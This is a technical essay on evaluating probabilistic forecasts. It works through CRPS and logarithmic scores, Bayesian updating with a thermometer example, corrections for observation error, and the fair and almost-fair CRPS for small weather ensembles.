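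In other cases distance matters. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) compares three forecasts of wind production over five ordered intervals. Each gives probability 0.6 to the middle interval, which then occurs. One forecaster puts the remaining 0.4 on the two neighbouring intervals, another puts it on the two outermost ones, and a third spreads it evenly over all four. The logarithmic score is the same for all three. The quadratic score is the same for the first two and better for the even spread. The ranked probability score is 0.08 for the forecast using the neighbouring intervals, 0.10 for the even spread and 0.16 for the forecast using the outermost intervals (computed).

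Du also objects to how the CRPS behaves under changes of variable. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, and a forecast of one can be converted exactly into a forecast of the other. The conversion preserves the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores but not the difference between their CRPS values. In Du's example, the forecaster with the better CRPS changes for wind speeds between 11.5 and about 11.9. This happens because the CRPS measures error in the units of the quantity, and an error of one metre per second means far more power in a strong wind than in a light one. A wind farm operator who cares about power should score forecasts of power.

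A single forecast that gave zero density to what happened makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts were. The CRPS stays finite, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) counts this in its favour because occasional misguided forecasts then matter less. Statisticians disagree about whether an infinite penalty is a fault. According to Buchweitz and colleagues, supporters say that the threat makes forecasters think carefully about unlikely events, while opponents say that it makes them add arbitrary small probabilities to be safe.

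Forecasters can also game density scores when the recorded values are discrete. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 prediction contest in which the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to place artificially tall, thin spikes of density on the exact values the data could take. A score based on the CDF removes this incentive, because the CDF depends on the probability a spike contains, not on its height.

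Du recommends that evaluators always include the logarithmic score. When forecasters supply a density, this takes little extra work and guards against the failures above. But an ensemble has no density. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that computing its logarithmic score requires first estimating a density from the members, whereas the CRPS needs only the members.

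## One temperature and one thermometer reading

The forecaster in the previous section already had the right distribution. In state estimation, that distribution must be computed by combining a forecast with an observation, both of which have errors. The simplest case has one temperature and one thermometer reading, and every quantity in it has a formula. The numbers in this section are computed from those formulas unless a source is named.

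### The update

A model forecasts a temperature in degrees Celsius. The forecast distribution is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. A thermometer then reads 12. The thermometer's errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are independent of the forecast's errors.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the forecast density at each temperature $T$ by the density of a reading of 12 if $T$ were the truth:

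$$p(T\mid 12)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(T-10)^2}{2\times 4}\Bigr)\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(12-T)^2}{2\times 1}\Bigr)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $T$, so the analysis distribution is normal too. Its inverse variance is the sum of the two inverse variances, 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, which makes the variance 1/1.25 = 0.8. Its mean weights the forecast and the reading by the same inverse variances:

$$\frac{0.25\times10+1\times12}{1.25}=11.6$$

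The analysis mean has moved 0.8 of the way from the forecast mean to the reading. (The weight equals the variance here only because the thermometer's error variance is 1.)

Dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt\pi$, as before, gives minimum expected scores of $2/\sqrt\pi=1.128$ degrees for the forecast and $\sqrt{0.8}/\sqrt\pi=0.505$ degrees for the analysis. The reading lowers the variance by 80 percent but the minimum expected score by only 55 percent, because that score is proportional to the standard deviation. Four independent readings of the same quality lower the minimum to 0.274 degrees, and a hundred lower it to 0.056, but it never reaches zero.

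### Why no other use of the reading does better

A forecaster with a thermometer needs a rule for turning each reading into a distribution. The forecaster could ignore the reading, copy it, or average it with the forecast in some other proportion. The theorem shows that the best rule is to issue the conditional distribution of the temperature given the reading, which is the analysis distribution.

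Tsyplakov (2011) proved this in a few lines in *Evaluating density forecasts*, while commenting on a dispute among statisticians about calibration, and called such a forecast "ideal" for the information it uses. Higher scores are better in that paper. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) gave a fuller version in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. Waghmare and Ziegel state that a scoring rule is proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of data and outcome, the conditional distribution of the outcome given the data minimises the expected score. If the score is strictly proper, any rule that reaches the minimum must agree with the conditional distribution, except on data that occur with probability zero.

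Across all the occasions when the thermometer reads 12, the true temperature follows the analysis distribution. Because the CRPS is proper, no other distribution has a lower average score on those occasions. The same holds for every other reading, and therefore for the average over all readings.

Ignoring the thermometer is one possible rule, so the exact analysis scores at least as well on average as the exact forecast. Holzmann and Eulert prove this for any increase in information, and show that the two averages are equal only if the extra information never changes the conditional distribution. In the example, the average score is 0.505 for the analysis and 1.128 for the forecast.

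The analysis also has a lower expected score than the forecast for each particular reading. Given a reading of 12, the true temperature has mean 11.6 and variance 0.8, so the expected score is 1.066 for the forecast and 0.505 for the analysis. If the thermometer had read exactly 10, the analysis would have kept the forecast's mean and only narrowed its spread, which would still have lowered the expected score from 0.620 to 0.505.

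The forecast can still score better than the analysis on a single occasion. Suppose the thermometer reads 12 and the true temperature is 10. The forecast distribution scores 0.467 and the analysis 1.122, because the reading was two degrees too high and shifted the analysis upward. When the reading is 12, the forecast scores better whenever the true temperature is below about 10.68, which happens in 15 percent of such cases.

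A reading can also raise the score that an exact forecaster expects, though not with normal distributions, where the analysis variance is the same for every reading. Suppose the temperature is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and a frost alarm is right with probability 0.9 at either temperature. Before the alarm's result is known, the minimum expected score is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.90. If the alarm sounds, the two temperatures are equally likely and the minimum rises to 2.50, but keeping the old probabilities would give an expected score of 4.10. If the alarm stays silent, the minimum falls to 0.12. The alarm sounds 18 percent of the time, so the minimum averages 0.55, which is lower than 0.90.

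### What calibration misses

The forecast and the analysis in the thermometer example are both calibrated, so over many occasions the truth lies inside each one's 90 percent interval 90 percent of the time. A test of calibration therefore can't tell them apart. Tsyplakov shows that the expected score of a calibrated forecast is the average of the minimum expected scores of its distributions. So the ranking of calibrated forecasts depends only on how narrow their distributions are, as measured by this score.

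Tsyplakov also constructs a series in which each value depends on the previous one through a transformation so complicated that ordinary tests detect no dependence. Someone who forecasts a standard normal distribution every time passes a standard test of whether the outcomes fall evenly across the quantiles of the forecasts, even though these forecasts leave out a great deal of information. A second forecaster, who knows the transformation, can predict the next value with a small variance $\lambda$. For $\lambda=0.01$, the CRPS is 0.564 for the first forecaster and 0.056 for the second.

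Extra information can improve the CRPS even when it leaves the best single guess unchanged. Holzmann and Eulert construct such cases for quantiles, and the previous section's example, where the standard deviation is either 2 or 0.5, is one for the median. A forecaster who learns each day which standard deviation applies has a minimum expected score of 0.705, against 0.764 for one who doesn't. Both forecasters' medians are always 0, so the errors of their medians are the same.

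### Which temperatures the average covers

The theorem averages jointly over true temperatures and readings, with the temperatures drawn from the forecast distribution. If the true temperature were always 14, a forecaster who always named 14 would score zero every time, but the Bayesian would not.

The exact analysis also loses some of its advantage over simpler forecasts when the true temperature is fixed. Its mean always lies one fifth of the way from the reading to 10. If the true temperature is $T$, the analysis mean is off by $-0.2\,(T-10)$ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The table compares the exact analysis's average score over many readings with the scores of the unchanged forecast distribution and of a normal distribution that ignores the model and is centred on the reading with standard deviation 1.

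| True temperature | Forecast | Analysis | Reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.467 | 0.453 | 0.564 |
| 12 | 1.205 | 0.506 | 0.564 |
| 14 | 2.906 | 0.658 | 0.564 |
| 16 | 4.873 | 0.895 | 0.564 |
| Drawn from the forecast distribution | 1.128 | 0.505 | 0.564 |

When the true temperature is more than about 2.9 degrees from 10, trusting only the thermometer gives a better score than the Bayesian analysis. The forecast distribution gives such temperatures a probability of about 14 percent, and the analysis does well enough at the others to score better overall. If temperatures that far from 10 were more common than that in reality, the forecast distribution would be wrong, and the theorem would not apply to an analysis built on it.

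This matters for experiments that measure the value of an observation by how much it improves the CRPS. In the table, the analysis improves on the forecast by 3 percent if the truth is 10 and by 77 percent if it is 14, against 55 percent on average. In *Quantity, quality, and timing*, Cao, Aalstad and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type for a glacier in Svalbard. They simulated a "true" glacier, made artificial observations of it with known errors, and used these to reweight 1,000 model runs by how well each run fitted them. They scored the results by the CRPS of the year's mass balance, which is the snow and ice the surface gains minus what it loses.

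In the lower part of the glacier, where melting dominates, one accurate albedo observation a year improved the CRPS by 71 percent (albedo is the share of sunlight the surface reflects). One observation with twice the error improved it by 24 percent, and ten such observations improved it by 90 percent. For snow depth, four observations with twice the error matched one accurate observation. This matches the thermometer calculation, in which four independent readings have the same combined inverse variance as one reading with half the error.

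The percentages come from favourable conditions. Cao and colleagues put the true parameters in the tails of the prior to make the test harder, which probably raised the prior's CRPS and left more room for improvement, as at 14 degrees in the table. They also chose the observation days by trying every day of the year and keeping the one that improved the score most, which a field team can't do without knowing the true values.

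Extra snow-depth observations made the score worse in the upper part of the glacier, where snow accumulates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only exact analyses. Cao and colleagues attribute the worse score to degeneracy, in which nearly all the weight falls on a handful of model runs and the ensemble no longer represents the posterior.

### The cost of a wrong analysis

Suppose the analyst gets the mean right and the spread wrong. Let $\sigma=\sqrt{0.8}$ be the correct standard deviation and $s$ the stated one. The difference between a draw from the stated distribution and the truth has variance $s^2+\sigma^2$, so the pair formula gives

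$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}$$

| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.894) | 0.505 | 0 |
| Half the correct value | 0.546 | 0.041 |
| Twice the correct value | 0.587 | 0.082 |
| Zero (the value 11.6 alone) | 0.714 | 0.209 |

The penalties are small compared with the minimum score. Halving the spread, which makes the stated variance a quarter of the true variance, raises the score by only 8 percent. A small relative error of $\delta$ in the standard deviation raises the score by a fraction of about $\delta^2/4$, so an error of 20 percent raises it by roughly 1 percent. Almost all of a typical analysis CRPS therefore comes from uncertainty that no one with the same data could remove, and the scores of two systems with quite different spreads may differ only in the second decimal place. Comparing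 the stated variance with the actual squared errors is a much more sensitive test. With the spread halved, the squared errors average four times the stated variance.

The spread is usually wrong because some assumption behind the update is wrong, which also makes the mean less accurate. If the analyst believes that the thermometer's standard deviation is 2 when it is really 1, the update gives the reading too little weight and the expected score is 0.641. If the analyst believes it is 0.5, the update gives the reading too much weight and the expected score is 0.576. Both scores are still far better than the forecast's 1.128. But if the analyst assumes 1 and the true value is above about 2.25, the expected score after updating is worse than the forecast's.

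Checking the variance of the reading minus the forecast mean can expose such mistakes. That variance should be 4 + 1 = 5. If it differs from 5 over many occasions, at least one of the assumed variances is wrong, or the errors are not independent. Talagrand's *Objective Validation and Evaluation of Data Assimilation* includes this kind of consistency check between assumed and observed error distributions among the main ways to evaluate an assimilation system, along with comparison against independent data.

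### Scoring against a second reading

So far every score has used the true temperature, which nobody outside a simulation knows. In practice the evaluator puts a measurement in its place. Suppose that a second thermometer, as accurate as the first and independent of it, gives a reading on each occasion, and the analyst doesn't use it. The difference between this reading and the analysis mean has variance 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and the expected score of the exact analysis against it is

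$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{0.8+1.8}-\frac{\sqrt{0.8}}{\sqrt\pi}=0.782$$

This is the same analysis that scores 0.505 against the truth. An evaluator who mistook the readings for the truth would also think the analysis overconfident, since only 73 percent of the readings fall within its 90 percent interval. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) illustrates the same effect with simulated data, where a perfect forecast looks too narrow against noisy observations.

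The distribution that scores best against the second reading has variance 1.8, which includes the instrument's error. It scores 0.757, so the analyst can improve the score by 0.025 by widening the analysis. Against the true temperature, the widened distribution scores 0.530, which is worse than the exact analysis by the same 0.025 because the divergence is symmetric. An evaluator who scores against the reading therefore ranks the worse description of the temperature first.

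Scoring against second readings also makes the first thermometer look less useful. The forecast distribution scores 1.265 against them, so the analysis appears to improve the CRPS by 38 percent, whereas the improvement against the truth is 55 percent. With a noisier second thermometer, the improvement would look smaller still, even though the analysis would be the same.

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) describes two problems with scoring forecasts against imperfect observations. Proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations, which may be worse forecasts of the truth. The scores also depend on the quality of the observations, so a change in that quality over the years can hide a real change in forecast performance.

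### Corrections for observation error

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to add the instrument's error to every forecast before scoring it. Bach and colleagues prove that this makes a proper score proper with respect to the noise, meaning that stating the temperature's true distribution gives the best expected score. The exact analysis then scores 0.757. An analysis already widened by that error scores worse, at 0.767, because the evaluator adds the error a second time. The ranking is now right, but the scores still include the instrument's noise, so they can't be compared between periods with different instruments.

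Ferro's corrections adjust the score so that, for any given truth, its average over the possible observation errors equals the score against the truth itself. For example, suppose a forecaster gives frost a probability of 0.3, and the record of whether frost occurred is wrong one time in ten, in either direction. On a night without frost, the Brier score against the truth is $0.3^2=0.09$. The corrected score that night is 0.04 if the record shows no frost, which has probability 0.9, and 0.54 if it shows frost, which has probability 0.1. Its average is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.09.

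For numerical quantities, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean and variance of the forecast. Its main component is the squared error, so the correction subtracts the variance of the observation error. In the example, the squared difference between the second reading and the analysis mean averages 1.8. Subtracting the observation error variance of 1 leaves 0.8, the true error variance of the analysis mean.

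The CRPS is harder to correct in this way. If a normal forecast has a larger variance than the instrument's, an evaluator can subtract the instrument's variance from the forecast's in the first term of the pair formula and leave the second term alone. For the forecast distribution, the first term then uses a variance of 3, and the average over readings is 1.128, the same as the score against the truth. For the analysis, the variance would be 0.8 − 1, which is negative. The correction is therefore unavailable when the analysis is more precise than the thermometer that checks it, which is when a correction would help most.

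Bessac and Naveau take another route, and their main example has the same structure as the thermometer problem: a normal truth plus normal noise. They replace the unknown score by its expected value given the reading:

$$s(F,r)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CRPS}(F,T)\mid R=r\bigr]$$

To calculate the corrected score, the evaluator finds the analysis distribution implied by the reading and averages the score over temperatures drawn from that distribution. For the forecast distribution and a reading of 12, the result is 1.066. Over all readings, the corrected score has the same average as the score against the true temperature, and it varies less from one occasion to the next.

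In simulations, Bessac and Naveau checked whether a statistical test based on the logarithmic score could tell imperfect forecasts from the perfect one, using 1,000 observations at a time. With the usual score and noisy observations, the test rejected even the perfect forecast too often, and more often as the noise grew. With the corrected score, it performed about as well as a test that had access to the truth. They also applied the method to wind speeds measured at a station in Wisconsin in January 2012, and again found that the corrected scores varied much less and had averages closer to the ideal value. No better measurements were available, so that ideal value comes from a fitted normal distribution, and the agreement depends partly on the fit.

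Ferro's correction requires the distribution of the instrument's errors, and Bessac and Naveau's also requires the distribution of the truth, which they take from climatology or a fitted model. By the decomposition in the previous section, their corrected score is the divergence between the forecast and the evaluator's analysis, plus the minimum expected score of that analysis. An evaluator with the wrong prior would therefore give the best score to forecasters who shared the mistake.

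### Scoring against a reading already used

An evaluator with only one thermometer may be tempted to score the analysis against the reading that went into it. The analysis mean lies four fifths of the way from the forecast mean to the reading, so what remains is one fifth of a difference whose variance is 5. Its variance is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, and the expected score is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{0.8+0.2}-\frac{\sqrt{0.8}}{\sqrt\pi}=0.293$$

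This is below 0.505, the lowest average score against the truth that anyone can achieve with this forecast and reading. An average analysis score below the minimum should make a reader suspect that the evaluator reused the data. The next table gives the expected scores of five strategies against each target.

| Stated distribution | True temperature | Second reading | Reading already used |
|---|---|---|---|
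| Exact analysis | 0.505 | 0.782 | 0.293 |
| Analysis widened for instrument error | 0.530 | 0.757 | 0.371 |
| Analysis that assumes an instrument error of 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.892 | 0.127 |
| The reading itself, with no spread | 0.798 | 1.128 | 0 |
| Forecast distribution | 1.128 | 1.265 | 1.265 |

In the last column, the closer an analysis stays to the reading, the better it scores, and copying the reading scores zero. Tuning a system on this column would lead its developers to trust the instruments completely. The reading is still a fair test of the forecast distribution, because the forecaster issued that distribution before the reading existed. That is why the last two entries in the bottom row are equal.

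Ferro's type of correction fails here because it requires the forecast to be unrelated to the observation's error. The squared difference between the reading and the analysis mean averages 0.2, and subtracting the instrument's variance gives −0.8. Bessac and Naveau's expectation remains valid because it is conditioned on the reading, and it gives 0.505 for the exact analysis. But this requires the right prior and the right error variance, and an evaluator who has both can already compute the exact analysis.

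Air quality researchers have studied the same problem with networks of monitoring stations. *Evaluation of Analysis by Cross-Validation. Part I* (2018) distinguishes active observations, which go into the analysis, from passive ones, which are held back. It finds that either kind can reveal a bias in the analysis, but only passive observations are useful for measures of variance. In the thermometer example, if the forecasts are one degree too warm on average, the analyses are 0.2 degrees too warm on average, and both the used and unused readings lie 0.2 degrees below them on average. But the variance of the difference between the reading and the analysis is 0.2 for the used reading and 1.8 for the unused one.

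*Evaluation of Analysis by Cross-Validation. Part II* (2017) uses the variance from passive observations to estimate the true error variance of the analysis, without assuming that the analysis is optimal. In the example, an analyst who wrongly assumes an instrument error with a standard deviation of 0.5 states an analysis variance of 0.235. The second readings differ from that analysis with a variance of 1.90. Subtracting the instrument's real variance of 1 gives the correct analysis variance, 0.90. The method still requires the real instrument variance, and withholding stations leaves the analysts with less data.

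### Scoring against an analysis

Weather centres often use an analysis as the truth because it covers the model's whole grid, including oceans with few instruments. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, call this a "dangerous practice" at short lead times, because the analysis depends on the forecast being checked. In the thermometer example, using the analysis mean in place of the truth lowers the mean squared error of the forecast mean from 4 to 3.2, and the CRPS of the forecast distribution from 1.128 to 1.013.

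Bowler and colleagues propose verifying forecasts against a perturbed analysis, which is a randomly chosen member of an ensemble of analyses. Such a member differs from the analysis mean by a random amount with variance 0.8, which raises the expected squared error from 3.2 back to the correct value of 4 and the CRPS back to 1.128. They derive the result for root-mean-square error, assuming that the analysis is optimal, its spread equals its real error, the ensemble is large, and the forecast is the one that went into the analysis. They expect no real system to meet these conditions exactly, but find that a perturbed analysis is still better than an unperturbed one in most cases. For instance, if an analyst thinks the thermometer's standard deviation is 2, the perturbed analysis gives a squared error of 3.25 and the unperturbed one gives 1.25, when the correct value is 4. The method can't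 be used to grade the analysis itself, because any analysis scored against its own members gets its own minimum expected score, however inaccurate it is.

The choice of analysis can change which forecasting system appears better, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found for record heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They compared two AI weather models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts over land in 2022. They verified all three against two of the centre's estimates of the past state of the atmosphere: its operational analysis and ERA5, a reanalysis that covers several decades with one fixed version of the centre's model. In ERA5, the temperature at a grid point broke its record for that month and hour in about 623,000 cases. In the operational analysis it did so in about 796,000, and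 only 317,000 cases were in both.

The AI models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, which had supplied training data for them. The systems were much closer when scored against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at a lead time of three days. An older AI model trained only on ERA5 had the worst results of all against the operational analysis in 2020, but it clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues conclude that the models inherit the biases of their training data.

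They tried two ways to settle the ranking. First, they scored the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models improved the Brier score for records by 7 and 10 percent at three days. Both analyses had already assimilated these stations, so the check is not fully independent, although none of the AI models trained on them directly. Second, they used an error-corrected Brier score that builds on Ferro's, treating each analysis in turn as the truth and estimating how often the other misclassified an event. After the correction, the AI models scored better whichever analysis they treated as the truth.

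The corrected score can be unreliable for the rarest events. Its formula divides by one minus the sum of the two misclassification rates. When that sum is nearly 1, the record gives almost no information about whether the event happened, and the correction becomes very large. Wessel and colleagues treat the result as unreliable when the divisor is below 0.05. They also let the error rates depend on the forecast probability, which keeps the score unbiased but makes it improper.

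## A small ensemble drawn from the true distribution

In the thermometer example, the forecaster could state the analysis distribution exactly. Most forecasters have only an ensemble, and its average score depends on the number of members, even if every member comes from the true distribution. Figures below without a named source are worked examples calculated from the formulas.

### The cost of having few members

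Let $G$ be the true distribution and $H$ its minimum expected score, which is half the average distance between two independent draws from $G$. Suppose that the ensemble consists of $M$ independent draws from $G$. The standard CRPS applies the pair formula to the members themselves:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

A member and the outcome are both draws from $G$, so the first term averages $2H$. The double sum has $M^2$ terms. In $M$ of them a member meets itself and the distance is zero, and the other $M(M-1)$ average $2H$ each. The second term therefore averages $(1-1/M)H$, and the expected score is

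$$2H-\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)H=\Bigl(1+\frac1M\Bigr)H$$

The extra $H/M$ comes from sampling error in the ensemble's CDF. At each threshold $x$, this CDF is the share of the $M$ draws at or below $x$, which has mean $G(x)$ and variance $G(1-G)/M$. That variance is the expected squared gap between the forecast CDF and the true one. It adds to the entropy's integrand, $G(1-G)$, so the integral grows by a factor of $1 + 1/M$.

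The last column of the table applies this to the thermometer's analysis distribution, which has a minimum expected score of 0.505 degrees.

| Members | Multiple of the minimum | Expected standard CRPS (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.009 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.673 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.510 |

A forecaster who gives only the analysis mean, 11.6, scores 0.714 on average. Two random draws from the exact analysis score worse than that, and it takes three to do better.

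According to scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, the standard CRPS of $M$ members drawn from a wrong distribution $F$ also exceeds the score of $F$ itself, by $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|/(2M)$ on average, a result that goes back to Ferro et al. (2008). This excess grows with the spread of $F$, so a forecaster with few members can lower the average score by drawing them from a distribution narrower than the truth. If the truth is standard normal, the best standard deviation to draw from is 0.38 with two members, 0.83 with ten and 0.96 with fifty.

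Differences in ensemble size can also reverse a ranking. When the truth is standard normal, an ensemble of ten members drawn from the true distribution has an average CRPS of 0.621. An ensemble of fifty members drawn from a normal distribution with half the true standard deviation averages 0.616, although that distribution is worse.

### The fair CRPS

The fair CRPS leaves out the pairs in which a member meets itself, and divides by the number of pairs that remain:

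$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{fair}}=\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The second term now has expected value $H$ when the members are independent draws from $G$, so the expected score is $2H-H=H$ for every $M \ge 2$. With one member the formula divides by zero, because spread cannot be estimated from a single value.

In the wind forecast of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16 metres per second, the members' average distance to the true value of 11 is 2.40, and the distances over all 25 ordered pairs of members sum to 76. The standard CRPS is 2.40 − 76/50 = 0.88, and the fair CRPS is 2.40 − 76/40 = 0.50. The difference of 0.38 is the average distance between two different members, 3.8, divided by $2M=10$.

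Ferro defined a score for ensembles as fair if its expected value is lowest when the members are random draws from the distribution of the outcome. The standard CRPS is not fair, since a two-member ensemble scores better on average with a standard deviation of 0.38 than with the true value of 1. The fair CRPS meets the definition whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the members behave as independent draws from a single distribution. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) corrects the logarithmic score for ensemble size in a similar way, but that correction is unbiased only if the members are normally distributed. Without the correction, the paper's logarithmic score favours ensembles with too much spread, whereas the standard CRPS favours ensembles with too little.

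The fair CRPS equals the score an infinitely large ensemble would have had when averaged over many draws of the members, but on one occasion it can be far from the score of the underlying distribution. It is commonly described as giving the infinite-ensemble score, as in *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026), which reports fair scores to compare ensembles of different sizes.

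### Why a fair score of zero is not a perfect forecast

If an ensemble has two members, 9 and 13, and the true value is 10, the members' distances to the truth are 1 and 3, with mean 2, and the distance between them is 4. For two members, the standard CRPS subtracts a quarter of the distance between them from the mean, giving 2 − 4/4 = 1, and the fair CRPS subtracts half, giving 2 − 4/2 = 0. The fair CRPS is zero whenever the two members lie on either side of the true value, while the standard CRPS is zero only if both equal it. For example, members of 0 and 1,000 have a fair CRPS of 0 and a standard CRPS of 250.

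The following rearrangement of the fair CRPS shows where the zeros come from:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{fair}}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(|x_i-y|+|x_j-y|-|x_i-x_j|\bigr)$$

If the truth lies between two members, their distances from it add up to the distance between them, and the pair contributes nothing. If both members are on the same side, the bracket is twice the distance from the truth to the nearer one. The fair CRPS is therefore never negative. In the wind example, 8, 9 and 10 lie below the truth and 12 and 16 above it. In the four pairs on the same side, the nearer member is 2, 1, 1 and 1 away from the truth. These distances sum to 5, and dividing by all ten pairs gives 0.50 again.

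With two members from the true distribution, these zeros are common. The two members and the outcome are three independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so the outcome falls between the members a third of the time, and the fair score is then zero. It averages $1.5H$ the rest of the time, so the overall average is $H$.

A forecaster can't gain by drawing two members from a very wide distribution. About half the time both members land on the same side of the truth, and the nearer one is then usually far from it. If the truth is standard normal and the members come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, the fair CRPS averages 2.377, the same as the CRPS of the distribution itself.

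### The almost fair CRPS

Larger ensembles can also have a fair score of zero, but only if at most one member lies below the truth, at most one lies above it, and the rest equal it exactly. Suppose an ensemble's four members are 10, 10, 10 and 50, and the truth is 10. The average distance to the truth is 10 and the subtracted term is 240/24 = 10, so the fair CRPS is 0, and it would still be 0 if the last member were 5,000.

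An evaluator of finished forecasts will rarely meet this case, but it matters to developers who train a neural network by adjusting it to lower the score, because nothing in the fair CRPS would then pull the stray member back. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, point out that developers often train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer to save computing time, and that this can make the problem more likely. (Coarse rounding makes exact ties more common.) Their remedy is a weighted average of the fair and standard versions, the almost fair CRPS:

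$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\alpha}=\alpha\,\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{fair}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1-\alpha}{M}$$

Lang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.95$. In the four-member example the standard CRPS is 10 − 240/32 = 2.5, so the almost fair score is 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. This score rises as the stray member moves farther away. For the members 9 and 13, the score is 0.05.

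The almost fair score keeps a little of the standard CRPS's bias. For members drawn from the true distribution, its expected value is $(1+\varepsilon)H$, which is 2.5 percent above the minimum with two members and 1.25 percent above it with four, the two ensemble sizes that Lang and colleagues used in training. The standard CRPS is 50 and 25 percent above the minimum. With two members and a standard normal truth, the expected almost fair score is lowest when the members are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.95, compared with 0.38 for the standard CRPS.

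The code computes the score pair by pair, using the rearranged formula above with $|x_i-x_j|$ multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. No term in that sum can be negative, and Lang and colleagues chose this form to avoid numerical instability at low precision. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, July 2026) still used the almost fair CRPS with $\alpha=0.95$ as the baseline for comparison with scores that treat many grid points jointly.

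### When the members are not independent draws

A forecaster who may issue only two values scores better on average by choosing them well than by drawing them at random. For a standard normal truth, the best choices are the lower and upper quartiles, −0.67 and 0.67. Their expected standard CRPS is 0.636, compared with 0.846 for two random draws and a minimum of 0.564 for the full distribution. Their expected fair CRPS is 0.298, far below the expected score of the true distribution, because the fair formula corrects for random sampling and these values were not drawn at random. The fair CRPS is therefore unsuitable for a list of quantiles.

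Post-processing, the statistical correction of a model's raw forecasts, can also make members dependent, because some methods correct each member using the values of the others. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, examines what happens when developers tune such methods on the fair CRPS. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the average distance between two members exceeds the average distance between two independent draws from the same distribution. The dependence lowers the expected fair CRPS by $\Delta/2$ and the expected standard CRPS by $\Delta(M-1)/(2M)$. The distortion is therefore larger for the fair version, and twice as large when there are two members.

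Roberts works this out first for an idealised ensemble that needs no correction. On each occasion there is a predictable signal, and the truth and every member each add their own independent noise to it. The signal and all the noise are standard normal, so even a forecaster who knows the signal can't average less than 0.564. The correction multiplies the ensemble mean by one constant and each member's deviation from that mean by another. Since the raw ensemble is already right, both constants should be 1. Roberts derives the constants that minimise the expected fair CRPS instead:

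| Members | Multiplier for deviations | Expected fair CRPS after correction | Ratio of spread to error of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.37 | 0.446 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.556 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.564 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.564 | 1.02 |

The ratio in the last column, which accounts for the number of members, should be 1. With three members, the correction makes the spread almost two and a half times too large, which lowers the fair CRPS by 21 percent, to a value below the minimum. With two members there is no best multiplier. Moving them farther apart always lowers the score, which approaches zero because the truth nearly always lies between members that are far enough apart.

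Minimising the standard CRPS does less harm in this example. It keeps the spread in line with the error for every ensemble size, but it pulls forecasts towards the long-term average. With three members, the variance of the forecasts over all occasions is only 69 percent of that of the observations, and with ten it is 90 percent. Roberts concludes that neither version is fair once the correction has made the members depend on one another.

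Roberts then trained two neural networks to correct weekly mean temperatures in the European Centre's 46-day forecasts, using data from 1959 to 2017 and the fair CRPS as the objective. The "ensemble transformer" adjusts each member based on the others. The "trajectory transformer" uses all the weeks of a single member's forecast but no information from other members, so the members stay independent.

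Trained on nine members, the ensemble transformer had a slightly lower fair CRPS than the trajectory transformer on held-out years, but its spread was about 20 percent too large. Trained on three, it had a much lower fair CRPS still, but its spread was 2.8 times its error, and both were about ten times as large as in the raw forecasts. A developer who looked only at the fair CRPS would have chosen the three-member version. The trajectory transformer performed nearly the same with three training members as with nine, and its spread matched its error.

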